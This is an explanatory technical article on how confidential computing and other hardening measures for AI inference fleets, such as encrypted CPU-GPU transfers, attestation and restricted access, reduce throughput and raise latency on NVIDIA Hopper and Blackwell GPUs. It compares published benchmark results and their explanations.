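# The throughput and latency cost of securing large AI inference fleets

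## What is a hardened inference fleet, and where can it lose speed?

Inference is the use of a trained AI model to answer requests, and an inference fleet is the set of servers on which a company does this. A hardened fleet has added protections against theft of the model, such as encrypted memory, encrypted links, restricted software and tight limits on who may log in. These protections use processor time or staff time, and some of this overhead reaches users as slower answers or fewer of them. How much reaches them depends on how the model produces text and which parts of a server the protections affect.

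### Why the serving fleet is a target

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they encode what the model can do. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from a security firm and an AI developer. Models are often served at one byte per weight, so a trillion weights take up a terabyte.

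*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, singled out a model's weights because they are the product of all the computing power, data and algorithmic work behind it. The report cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival would have to pay for all of that work again to reproduce the weights, but a thief who copies them needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it, and can then use the model without monitoring or restrictions.

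A company cannot keep a model's weights locked away, because it needs them to run the model. It also has to run the model in many places, because one copy can generate only a limited amount of text per second. A company that wants a hundred times that output needs roughly a hundred copies, each on its own group of GPUs, the processors that do a model's arithmetic. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested a server with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs, each with 288 GB of memory. A terabyte of weights would fill most of the memory of four of them.

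Every copy of a model's weights gives thieves another place to steal them from. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the known routes of attack, and notes that one such copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security. Encrypting the weights on disk protects them only until the server starts running the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the calculations need direct access to the weights, and that methods for computing on encrypted weights are not yet practical at this scale. A serving machine therefore holds usable weights for as long as it is in service. The weights' size is the defender's one natural advantage, because a thief has to move terabytes, and bulk copying is easier to notice or block.

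A hardened inference fleet does not need to serve customers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the leading labs. A primary use case in the draft is a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. Such a lab would run many copies of its strongest model as researchers, and the draft's forecast is that this internal work will become worth more than selling access to the model.

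The "SL5" in the draft's title stands for Security Level 5, the highest of the five levels RAND defined. A system at this level could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the world's most capable state attackers. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to the work of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

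In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that companies or governments could build with proven technology. The report recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access make them a poor fit for general use.

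### How a model serves requests, and how engineers measure it

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three English words make about four tokens. Each request goes through two phases, as described in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* by Verma and Drean (2026), whose company, Tinfoil, sells confidential inference. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. This large burst of arithmetic keeps the GPU busy and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, the model generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before.

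Each new token also depends on all the tokens before it. The server stores intermediate results for those earlier tokens in the KV cache (short for "keys" and "values", two quantities in the model's attention layers) so that it does not have to recalculate them at each step. The cache grows with the length of the text and shares GPU memory with the model's weights. When memory runs short, the server can move a conversation's cache to CPU memory and fetch it back later, or discard it and repeat the prefill.

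Decoding one request at a time leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle, because reading the weights from memory for each token takes far longer than the arithmetic. Servers therefore batch requests, generating one token for each of them in the same pass so that the weights are read only once. The number of requests in progress at once is called the concurrency. Raising it adds little time per step at first but more later, and the memory needed for KV caches eventually limits it.

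Engineers describe the result with three numbers. Time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token. Time per output token (TPOT), which many sources call inter-token latency, is the average gap between the tokens that follow. Throughput is the number of tokens per second that a GPU, a server or a fleet generates for all its requests together. Two approximations connect them:

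time for an answer of *n* tokens ≈ TTFT + (*n* − 1) × TPOT

decode throughput ≈ concurrency ÷ TPOT

A server with 64 requests in progress, a TTFT of half a second and a TPOT of 20 milliseconds generates 64 ÷ 0.020 = 3,200 tokens per second, and a 1,000-token answer takes about 20.5 seconds. If a security check delays the start of every request by half a second, TTFT doubles, but the full answer takes only about 2% longer. Throughput does not change as long as other requests keep the GPU occupied.

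Suppose instead that encryption adds 2 milliseconds to each decode step. TPOT rises to 22 milliseconds, and throughput falls to about 2,900 tokens per second, a loss of 9%. The operator can recover most of that loss by raising the concurrency to about 70, if memory allows and the larger batch does not lengthen the step much, but each answer still arrives more slowly. If one server in ten is down for maintenance, the fleet loses a tenth of its capacity, but requests on the other servers run as fast as before, provided no queue builds up.

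So a single "overhead" percentage can mislead. Yin and Wang of Phala, which also sells confidential computing, found that confidential mode on the B300 server cut serving throughput by 13–27% and more than doubled the time to restore a saved KV cache, though these figures come mostly from single benchmark runs. Added latency matters more for an AI agent working through a long chain of dependent steps, while lost throughput matters more for a backlog of independent tasks.

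### What confidential computing protects

Companies have long encrypted data on disk and in transit. Confidential computing also protects data while it is in use. On an ordinary server, the host software can read everything in memory, and so can an administrator or intruder who controls that software. Confidential computing runs the workload inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine.

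On the CPU side, this area is usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a self-contained computer simulated in software on a larger one, and features such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt its memory against the host. NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the CPU and GPU sides work together. In confidential mode, the GPU keeps its working data in a protected region of its own memory that the host cannot read, and the GPU cannot access the confidential virtual machine's private memory. Data and commands pass between the two through a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that holds only encrypted contents. This extra step causes much of the slowdown in confidential mode.

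Before releasing any weights to a machine, the model's owner wants evidence of what is running on it. Attestation supplies this at start-up:

1. The GPU boots, and it runs only firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature.
2. The driver inside the confidential virtual machine and the GPU's firmware agree on a shared encryption key.
3. The GPU produces a report on its firmware and settings, signed with a private key that NVIDIA fused into the chip during manufacture.
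4. A verification service compares this report, and matching evidence from the CPU, with known good values.
5. If everything matches, the owner's systems release the key that decrypts the weights, and the GPU can start work.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event that adds no delay to individual requests. The delay occurs when servers restart or join the fleet, so a fleet that frequently moves machines between jobs will incur it more often.

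Confidential computing is useful even to a lab that owns its data centre. A large part of its purpose there is to protect the model from the lab's own administrators and from anyone who has stolen their credentials. RAND's benchmarks call for confidential computing from Security Level 4 upward. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that, at those levels, an owner may want to keep the weights out of its own direct reach from the start of training. For labs that rent their machines, NVIDIA now also offers a "bare-metal" version of confidential computing, in which the lab runs a dedicated server itself and the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted area.

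### What each chip generation encrypts

The design assumes that an attacker with access to the host can read or alter any data that leaves the chips. Confidential mode therefore encrypts data that leaves the chips, but not data inside them, where the computation happens.

| Part of the server | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| CPU memory of the confidential virtual machine | Encrypted | Encrypted |
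| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink, the fast link between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU's on-package memory | Fenced off, not encrypted | Fenced off, not encrypted |
| GPU cores | Not encrypted | Not encrypted |

The GPU's main memory sits in the same package as the processor. NVIDIA guards it with access controls that block reads from outside, so the GPU does not have to decrypt each byte before using it, and calculation stays fast. Yin and Wang found almost no slowdown in the GPU's arithmetic, as did Verma and Drean. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports the same.

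The GPU generations differ in how they protect NVLink traffic. In its multi-GPU mode, a Hopper server assigns all eight GPUs to one confidential virtual machine and leaves the traffic between them unencrypted, on the reasoning that no other tenant shares the link. Blackwell encrypts that traffic for up to eight GPUs. The owner can also divide a B300 server into confidential groups of one, two or four GPUs for different tenants. In the next generation, Rubin, the rack-sized Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts the links among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat.

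The protection has limits that matter at SL5. NVIDIA's design counters basic physical attacks, such as a probe on the cable between CPU and GPU, but Nertney and Mandakolathur place sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. Thiergart and colleagues count this among Blackwell's gaps. They also object that the GPU's memory isolation depends on the CPU's trusted environment when it should be independent. Yin and Wang point out that tenants on B300 servers cannot yet use attestation to check the host software that routes traffic between GPUs. An owner who expects state attackers has to compensate for these gaps with guarded buildings, isolated networks and rules for staff.

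### The four layers of hardening and their costs

The first layer, confidential GPUs, adds overhead to every transfer between CPU and GPU. Decode makes these transfers for every token, so the overhead raises TPOT and lowers throughput. It also slows bulk transfers, such as loading the weights or restoring a saved KV cache.

Encrypting the links between GPUs also slows inference when a model is too large for one GPU. The GPUs that share the model must exchange partial results many times per token, and the slowdown tends to grow with the number of GPUs. Traffic that leaves the server, such as between prefill and decode machines, needs protection too.

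Locked-down serving software means that servers run only code that the company has reviewed and signed. A signed program runs as fast as an unsigned one, but when an engineer finds a way to speed up serving, the fleet keeps running the slower version until the review is complete. Engineers also can't use the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that this mode switches the counters off because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. To find a bottleneck with those counters, an engineer has to reproduce it in a separate developer mode.

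Restricted operator access limits who can log in to the machines, and may require a second person to approve sensitive actions. It doesn't change TTFT or TPOT on a healthy server, but a faulty server can stay out of service for longer. RAND's benchmark for SL5 explicitly puts security above availability, and forbids staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to debug a critical failure in production. These restrictions leave GPUs idle for longer and take up more of the maintenance staff's time.

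## Why does a GPU in confidential mode serve tokens more slowly?

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's own calculations. Yin and Wang had a B300 multiply large matrices, the operation that makes up most of a language model's arithmetic, and it ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. They also recorded 96,000 multiplications as a single job that the GPU could finish without contacting the CPU. That job took 0.12% longer in confidential mode (7.04 seconds instead of 7.03). *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, 2025) found that in standard benchmark programs on an H100, a Hopper GPU, the work on the GPU took 0.48% longer on average. The one larger loss was in a test of the B300's own memory, where speed fell by about 9%.

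Most of the slowdown on a single GPU comes from communication between the GPU and the CPU. The CPU runs the serving program, which decides which requests to batch and tells the GPU what to do. Each piece of GPU work is called a kernel, and the command to run it is a kernel launch. According to Verma and Drean, a single prefill or decode step can involve hundreds to thousands of launches. At each decode step, the CPU also sends the GPU short lists of numbers describing the batch, and the GPU sends back the tokens it has chosen. All this amounts to only a few kilobytes per token, so the number of exchanges matters more than their size.

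### The path between CPU and GPU

On an ordinary server, the CPU writes commands into a queue in its own memory. The GPU reads the queue and fetches any data it needs by direct memory access, without further help from the CPU. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's driver has to move everything through the bounce buffer instead. Yang and colleagues break a copy to the GPU into five steps:

1. The program prepares the data in the virtual machine's private memory.
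2. A CPU core encrypts the data with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also adds a tag for detecting tampering.
3. The CPU copies the encrypted data into the bounce buffer.
4. The GPU's copy hardware fetches it from there.
5. The GPU decrypts the data and stores it in its own protected memory.

Results return by the same route in reverse. The GPU has dedicated circuits for encryption, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, their reconstruction of the H100's confidential mode. The CPU encrypts and decrypts in software, on an ordinary core. A large copy passes through the bounce buffer in pieces of about half a megabyte. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid of the firm Confidential.ai recorded 17,505 decryption calls during a transfer of 8.25 GiB from a B200, each of about 517 KB, which matches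 the size of the buffer.

The cipher also requires both ends of a channel to process messages in the same order. Each message needs a fresh counter value, and Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the two ends keep their own counters so that an attacker cannot replay an old message.

Commands need protection too, since an attacker who could alter them might redirect the GPU's work. Gu and colleagues traced how NVIDIA's memory-management driver submits its commands. The driver encrypts a list of commands and places it in shared memory with an encrypted routine for launching it. A small program already on the GPU decrypts the routine, which then decrypts the command list and starts it on another part of the chip. The driver receives encrypted signals when the work is done. Every submission, however small, goes through all these steps. Gu and colleagues could not trace ordinary kernel launches,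 which go through a closed part of NVIDIA's software, but they expect a similar mechanism there.

### What a copy costs

The most visible loss is in bandwidth. On the B300, Yin and Wang measured 55.5 GB/s from CPU to GPU in normal mode and 11.3 GB/s, about a fifth as much, in confidential mode. An H200, a Hopper GPU, reached 10.0 GB/s. Asad and Grunseid measured roughly 10 GB/s on the B200 and found that one core of their CPU could encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s. On the older server that Yang and colleagues used, one core could encrypt 3.36 GB/s, and copies reached 3.03 GB/s.

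Yin and Wang conclude that the small number of secure channels in NVIDIA's copy hardware limits bandwidth, although these pairs of figures suggest that the limit is a single core's encryption speed. They tested the role of encryption by turning off CPU features. Without the processor's AES instructions, two-way bandwidth fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s, so encryption is clearly part of the transfer path. But when they disabled only the newer instructions that process more data at once, bandwidth fell by just 3.4%.

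Programmers normally speed up copies by running several at once on separate CUDA streams, which are queues that the GPU can serve in parallel (CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs). In confidential mode, this barely helps. Yin and Wang made 32-byte copies from the B300 and measured 40 microseconds (µs) per copy with one stream and 39 µs with sixteen. In normal mode, the time fell from 17 to 13 µs.

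Using more CUDA contexts does raise bandwidth. A context is a program's working environment on a GPU. A program usually sets up only one, and all the program's streams belong to it. On an RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell card without NVLink, Yin and Wang raised bandwidth from about 5 GB/s with one context to about 35 GB/s with 24. This result narrows Asad and Grunseid's claim that only about one core can encrypt at a time for each GPU, so that only more GPUs would help. In their test, bandwidth to the GPU fell from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s as they tried up to sixteen CPU threads, but all the threads shared one context.

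Copies in confidential mode also hold up the program that requests them. In normal mode, a program can request an asynchronous copy and keep running while the hardware does the work. Yin and Wang found that in confidential mode the same request blocks the CPU thread until the transfer finishes, with no warning from the software.

This slows decode, according to Verma and Drean, because the serving program has to collect the new tokens from the GPU at the end of each step. Normally the program queues this copy of a few bytes and prepares the next step while the GPU is still busy. If the copy request blocks, the program starts preparing late, and the whole GPU can sit idle once for every token while it waits for the next step.

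### What a kernel launch costs

Asad and Grunseid isolated launch time with a small test program that used no serving software. On one B200, a launch took 3.45 µs in normal mode and 15.7 µs in confidential mode, an increase of about 12 µs. Waiting for the GPU to signal that it had finished took about 1.6 µs in either mode, so the added time comes from submitting the command.

| Source | GPU | Normal launch | Confidential launch | Ratio |
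|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs | 4.6 |
| Verma and Drean | B300 | 7.4 µs | 26 µs | 3.5 |
| Verma and Drean | H200 | not given | not given | about 2.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | H100 | not given | not given | 1.42 on average |

The overhead also depends on how the operator configures the server. When Asad and Grunseid put eight B200s into one confidential group, a launch took about 31 µs, and they advise treating 12 µs as a minimum. Verma and Drean likewise found that the overhead on Blackwell doubled when they switched from single-GPU to multi-GPU mode. They saw no such jump on Hopper and could not explain the difference.

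The sources disagree about why launches are slow. Yang and colleagues recorded the software calls behind a launch on the H100 and found that their number grew from about 37 to about 52. Many of the extra calls were requests from the virtual machine to the host, for example to set up shared memory. Yang and colleagues attribute the slow launches to these requests, which take longer under Intel's TDX. Verma and Drean also found most of the overhead in the setup before encryption.

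Asad and Grunseid instead blame the encrypted channel to the GPU System Processor, a small control processor on the GPU, and cite Gu and colleagues. That citation is weak support, because Gu and colleagues found that this processor communicates only with the part of the driver that runs in the operating system's kernel, whereas launches take place almost entirely in the closed-source part that runs alongside the application. The 12 µs was measured directly, so it holds whichever explanation is right, but only NVIDIA can say how much of it a software update could remove.

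### From launches to tokens per second

Asad and Grunseid turn the launch cost into a simple formula:

added time per decode step ≈ submissions per step × 12 µs

They apply it to Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, running on one B200 under vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. With eight requests in the batch, each step produces eight tokens. Throughput was 1,772 tokens per second in normal mode and 1,179 in confidential mode, so:

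normal step: 8 ÷ 1,772 = 4.51 ms

confidential step: 8 ÷ 1,179 = 6.79 ms

added time: 6.79 − 4.51 = 2.28 ms

implied submissions: 2.28 ms ÷ 12.3 µs ≈ 185

(The last line uses the unrounded launch overhead.) Each step takes 50% longer, which cuts throughput by a third. The CPU spent only 0.5% of its time on encryption during this run, so the cipher's computation cannot be the cause.

If the number of submissions is the problem, the remedy is to send fewer of them. A CUDA graph does this by recording a sequence of kernels once and replaying it with a single command. Asad and Grunseid measured the effect on an imitation of a language model with 36 layers and about 181 launches per decode step:

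| How the CPU submits the work | Normal step | Confidential step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One launch at a time ("eager" mode) | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 times |
| The whole step as one CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 times |

The GPU does the same arithmetic in both rows, and nearly all of the penalty disappears when the launches are removed. Real servers fall between these two cases. In the Qwen3.5-9B run, vLLM used graphs but split them at every attention layer, so the CPU still had to submit many pieces at each step.

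The formula is a rough guide. In the eager test, the added time is 3,714 µs, or about 20 µs for each of the 181 launches, well above the formula's 12 µs. In other cases the formula will overestimate the added time because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a CPU can send commands while the GPU is still working on earlier ones. If each kernel runs for 100 µs, a launch that takes 16 µs is ready long before the GPU needs it and adds no delay. But if each kernel runs for only 5 µs, the GPU has to wait for nearly every command. Launch overhead therefore matters most for small models and small batches, where kernels are short.

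### Launches or blocked copies?

Yin and Wang studied a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on one B300 with 128 concurrent requests. Confidential mode raised the time per output token from 21.5 to 30.2 ms. They reject the launch explanation because running the model without CUDA graphs, which multiplies the number of launches, slowed both modes equally.

A profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time, traced 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds of added time to a single operation, in which vLLM reserves new memory for a short list of numbers and copies the list to the GPU. vLLM does this six times per decode step. Each call took 32 µs in normal mode and 1,389 µs in confidential mode, so the six calls add about 8.1 ms to a step, close to the 8.7 ms that Yin and Wang observed.

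The paper attributes the slowdown to a fixed setup time of roughly 330 µs for every transfer between CPU and GPU. This is its weakest figure, because it was inferred from timings inside the virtual machine without tracing the driver. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results, in which 32-byte copies took 40 µs and copies into memory that vLLM had already reserved took 31 µs. Even at 330 µs each, six transfers would add only 2 ms per step, less than a quarter of the slowdown.

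Asad and Grunseid's data support the lower figures. Their 4 KB copies ran at 0.13 GB/s, or about 31 µs each, and encryption took only about 3 µs of that. So an ordinary small copy in confidential mode seems to take 30 to 40 µs. A call that lasts 1,389 µs probably spends most of its time waiting for something else.

Yin and Wang's own experiments also support this. They changed vLLM to reuse memory instead of reserving it afresh at each step, but this did not help. Combining some of the copies saved about 1 ms. Changing the schedule made a large difference. By default, vLLM collects the tokens of one step while it prepares the next. When Yin and Wang made it finish collecting the tokens before preparing the next step, confidential mode added only 0.36 ms per step compared with the same schedule in normal mode.

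That result suggests that launch overhead doesn't always lengthen the step. If this model needed as many submissions as Qwen3.5-9B, the formula would predict at least 2.3 ms of overhead. Most likely, each step gave the GPU more than 20 ms of work, so the launches happened during that work without lengthening the step. The main loss came from copies that confidential mode prevents from overlapping.

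The cause of the smaller model's slowdown is less clear. Asad and Grunseid say that vLLM splits the step into exactly 185 submissions, but they calculated this number by dividing the gap by the launch time and report no separate count. Later in the paper, they describe the same 50% slowdown as a typical sign of blocked token copies. Launches and blocked copies cannot each account for the full 2.28 ms.

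Kernel launches add to the slowdown when a server runs in eager mode, without CUDA graphs. In Verma and Drean's tests of vLLM, eager mode added 25 to 35 percentage points to the decode overhead. Asad and Grunseid found that it raised the slowdown on Qwen3.5-9B from 1.50 to 1.94 times. Yin and Wang found that eager mode made no difference, but this may hold only for large batches, where the GPU is busy enough to hide the extra launches.

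Launch overhead causes most of the slowdown when the CPU sends many short kernels one by one, while blocked copies cause most of it when graphs have already removed most launches and the serving program relies on overlap to keep the GPU busy. The Qwen3.5-9B test lies somewhere between these conditions. Counting its launches and repeating the run without overlap would show how much each factor contributes.

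Such a test is difficult because confidential mode restricts more than the GPU's performance counters. Asad and Grunseid report that the GPU's event timers can return negative values and that NVIDIA's profiler stops tracing GPU work. To time individual submissions, they had to switch the GPU to a debug mode that adds overhead, so they took their throughput figures from separate runs.

### Which bounce buffer, and what happens to pinned memory?

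The sources also differ on which memory serves as the bounce buffer. Verma and Drean give the example of SWIOTLB, a general pool of shared memory that Linux keeps for devices. Asad and Grunseid monitored that pool and saw only disk and network traffic. The GPU's data went through separate buffers that NVIDIA's driver manages. Their evidence is stronger because they observed the traffic directly, and it agrees with NVIDIA's description of the driver's role. Enlarging the Linux pool is therefore unlikely to speed up GPU copies. Both kinds of buffer require the same encryption and extra copying, which only a direct, trusted connection such as TDISP would remove.

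Pinned memory is a more practical matter. This is CPU memory that the operating system promises not to move, so that the GPU can fetch data from it directly. Ordinary "pageable" memory needs an extra copy first, and standard advice is to use pinned memory wherever speed matters. On the B300, Verma and Drean found that confidential mode reverses this advice:

| Type of CPU memory | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
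|---|---|---|
| Pinned | 55.7 GB/s | 4–11 GB/s |
| Pageable | 19.2 GB/s | 15.0 GB/s |

Yang and colleagues found the two types of memory almost equally fast on the H100 in confidential mode. They infer that NVIDIA's software silently replaces pinned memory with another mechanism, which moves encrypted blocks of memory when the CPU or GPU accesses them. Asad and Grunseid say that confidential virtual machines on their B200 system do not support pinned memory, so requesting it brings no benefit.

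These accounts differ on the mechanism, and the tests used different GPUs and driver versions. They agree that the GPU can no longer fetch data directly from pinned memory, which removes the reason for using it. Verma and Drean guess that NVIDIA has not yet optimised the pinned path for confidential mode. Whether memory is pinned matters little for bandwidth during decode, because each token involves so little data. It matters more for bulk transfers such as loading a model.

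Yang and colleagues did find one case in which the GPU's own work slows down a lot. Some programs leave their data in CPU memory and let the GPU fetch it on demand while a kernel runs. In confidential mode, each fetch has to be encrypted, and these kernels took 189 times as long on average as kernels whose data was already on an ordinary GPU. Even without confidential mode, fetching on demand makes kernels take about five times as long. A server that keeps its weights and KV cache in GPU memory avoids the problem.

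### Why faster GPUs lose a larger share

A new generation of GPUs shortens the arithmetic in each step but does not shorten the trip through the bounce buffer. The relative slowdown is the added time divided by the normal step time:

relative slowdown = added time ÷ normal step time

For Qwen3.5-9B on the B200, confidential mode adds 2.28 ms to a normal step of 4.51 ms, a slowdown of about 50%. If a future GPU halved the normal step to about 2.26 ms and the added time stayed the same, the slowdown would rise to about 100%, and the loss of throughput would rise from a third to a half. In confidential mode, the model would still run faster than on the B200, at about 1,760 tokens per second, but the operator would lose a larger share of the new chip's throughput.

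Yin and Wang saw this pattern on real hardware. In confidential mode, the same kind of workload lost about 10% of its throughput on the RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300, even though a single context copied data at nearly the same speed on both, between 11 and 12 GB/s. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the B300 needed a newer version of vLLM.

Confidential mode also adds more time to each launch on Blackwell than on Hopper. Verma and Drean found that it multiplied the launch time by about 2.0 on Hopper and by 3.5 on the Blackwell B300. Blackwell servers also have less arithmetic time in which to hide this delay.

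The same ratio explains why the penalty shrinks under heavier loads. Larger batches, larger models and longer texts all give the GPU more work per step, while the number of launches and small copies stays roughly the same. If a bigger batch made the normal step take 15 ms, the same 2.28 ms would add only 15%, which is about what Asad and Grunseid project for unmodified vLLM at production batch sizes.

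## How much speed does a single confidential GPU lose on Hopper and on Blackwell?

In published tests, a single confidential GPU lost anywhere from almost none to about 40% of its throughput. The loss was larger in one case with speculative decoding, which generates several tokens at a time. On Hopper, most losses were under 17%. On Blackwell, busy servers with unpatched software usually lost between 11% and 39%, but the loss was about 1% with the best-patched software.

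The sources calculate their percentages in different ways. Some divide the gap by the confidential figure, and others report the added time per token. Both methods give a higher number than the share of normal throughput that is lost, which is the measure used here unless stated otherwise:

throughput loss = 1 − (confidential throughput ÷ normal throughput)

### Hopper

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, ran three open models under vLLM on an H100 and an H200. With one request at a time, the H100 lost 6.9% of its throughput on Llama-3.1-8B, 4.6% on Phi-3-14B and nothing measurable on Llama-3.1-70B. The H200 lost 8.8%, 6.2% and 2.3% on the same models. The paper concludes that throughput falls by less than 7% for typical queries and hardly at all for larger models.

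The result for the largest model is weak evidence about large models in general, because the model ran so slowly in the test. To fit Llama-3.1-70B on one GPU, the team compressed its weights to 4 bits each, and it then generated only about 2.5 tokens per second, or one every 400 ms. Confidential mode added about 0.55 ms to a 7.6 ms step on the 8-billion-weight model. The same delay would lengthen a 400 ms step by 0.14%, too little for the test to detect. A production server generates tokens many times faster, so the same delay would be a larger share of each step.

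Two academic teams also found small losses on most models. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured losses of 4–8% on the H100, which shrank as batches and prompts grew. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, tested an H100 on Microsoft Azure with AMD's SEV-SNP. Averaged over batch sizes from 1 to 128, confidential mode reduced requests per second by 22% on a 3-billion-parameter model and by 0.3% on a 32-billion-parameter model. However, the overhead rose sharply at batch sizes of 32 and above, the opposite of what Chrapek and colleagues found, and Biderman and colleagues do not explain why.

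Losses were larger when Wang, Waqas and Smith loaded an H100 to capacity for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). The team, from Mozilla's advertising-technology subsidiary Anonym, tested two models on Google Cloud. Mistral-7B is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its weights for every token. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few specialised sub-networks and so uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token. The team kept a fixed number of requests in progress during each trial and averaged three trials at each load level.

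Mistral-7B approached its limit at 80 to 100 concurrent requests in both modes. At 100, it completed 1.54 requests per second in normal mode and 1.32 in confidential mode, a loss of 14%. Qwen3-30B-A3B's throughput stopped rising at 32 concurrent requests in confidential mode, when it completed 0.84 per second. In normal mode, throughput rose up to 40 concurrent requests, when it completed 1.01 per second, so the loss at that level was 17%.

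When a server is near capacity, a modest loss of throughput can cause a very long wait. With 32 concurrent requests for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the median time to first token was 2.9 seconds in normal mode and 20.8 seconds in confidential mode, because only the confidential server was full. An operator who sizes a fleet from tests at low load could encounter this delay unexpectedly.

Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity on similar servers as a starting point. They calculate the extra capacity by dividing the throughput lost in confidential mode by the throughput that remains, so a fleet that loses 17% of its throughput needs about 20% more GPUs to make up for it.

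The same paper reports that TTFT rose by 22% for Mistral-7B and 28% for Qwen3-30B-A3B when requests arrived at a fixed rate. These figures do not show how much delay confidential mode adds to a single request, because the server was far over capacity. It received 10 requests per second for Mistral-7B, more than six times the rate it completed in the other test. Even in normal mode, the average request waited about 280 seconds for its first token. Nearly all of that time was spent in the queue, and the queue moved more slowly in confidential mode because throughput was 15% lower.

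Yin and Wang tested one H200 as a check on their Blackwell results. Running Qwen3.6-27B under vLLM, the GPU generated 3,497 tokens per second in normal mode and 3,106 in confidential mode, a loss of 11%. Most of this loss occurred only with asynchronous scheduling, the default setting under which vLLM collects one step's tokens while it prepares the next. With the setting off, the GPU generated 3,174 tokens per second in normal mode and 3,133 in confidential mode, a loss of 1.3%. The gap narrowed mostly because normal mode slowed by 9%, while confidential mode sped up by less than 1%.

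### Blackwell

On a single B300, the speed loss depended heavily on the workload. Yin and Wang measured a loss of 1.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, when requests arrived at a fixed rate of 1.19 per second. Two dense models lost 13% and 14%, and two mixture-of-experts models lost 25% and 28%.

When requests arrive slowly, the server has idle time between them, and slower steps use up some of that time without reducing the number of tokens generated. The 1.1% figure therefore does not measure lost capacity, and the same server might lose far more if requests arrived as fast as it could handle them.

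According to Yin and Wang, mixture-of-experts models lose more speed than dense models because choosing experts for each token adds small exchanges between CPU and GPU. They also use fewer weights per token, which probably makes each step shorter, so a fixed delay takes up a larger share of it. In normal mode, the mixture-of-experts Qwen3.6-35B-A3B generated 5,282 tokens per second, compared with 3,302 for the dense Qwen3.6-27B.

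Qwen3.6-27B's loss varied between tests: 13% in the main comparison, 21% in a scheduling test, 22% in a series of runs at different concurrency levels and 26% under a profiler. The last three figures are for 128 concurrent requests. Yin and Wang explain that the 13% is an average over a whole run, including start-up, while the 26% covers only steady operation. The higher figures are the better guide for a fleet that runs around the clock. DeepSeek V4 Flash ran 1.56 to 1.69 times slower in confidential mode with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, a loss of 36–41%.

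Verma and Drean measured similar losses for Gemma 4 31B under unpatched vLLM on a B300 with eight concurrent requests. The loss was 22% with 128-token prompts and answers, and 11% with 8,192-token prompts and 512-token answers, which give the GPU more work per request.

Losses on the B200 also varied widely in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Asad and Grunseid used SGLang, another open-source serving program. Like vLLM, it normally prepares the next step while the GPU is still working, which is called overlap scheduling. At 16 to 64 concurrent requests, Qwen3-8B lost 34–39% of its throughput with overlap scheduling, while Nemotron-3-Super-120B lost only 1.7–2.8% without it. Nemotron cannot use overlap scheduling, with or without confidential computing, because part of the model keeps an internal state that each step must finish updating before the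 next can begin.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the difference between these results to the scheduling setting, but the results also come from very different models. At 64 concurrent requests, a normal step took 21.8 ms on Nemotron, and confidential mode added 0.36 ms. On Qwen3-8B, a normal step took 5.5 ms, and confidential mode added 2.8 ms. If it had added only 0.36 ms there too, Qwen3-8B would still have lost about 6%. So the lost overlap explains most of the gap, but a fast small model will lose more than 2% even without overlap.

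The 0.36 ms matches what Yin and Wang found on the B300 with overlap turned off, using a different model and serving program. Although there are only two results, they suggest that confidential mode adds about a third of a millisecond to each step even when there is no overlap to disrupt. Asad and Grunseid attribute this delay to about 11 microseconds of encryption setup, but that would explain only about a thirtieth of it.

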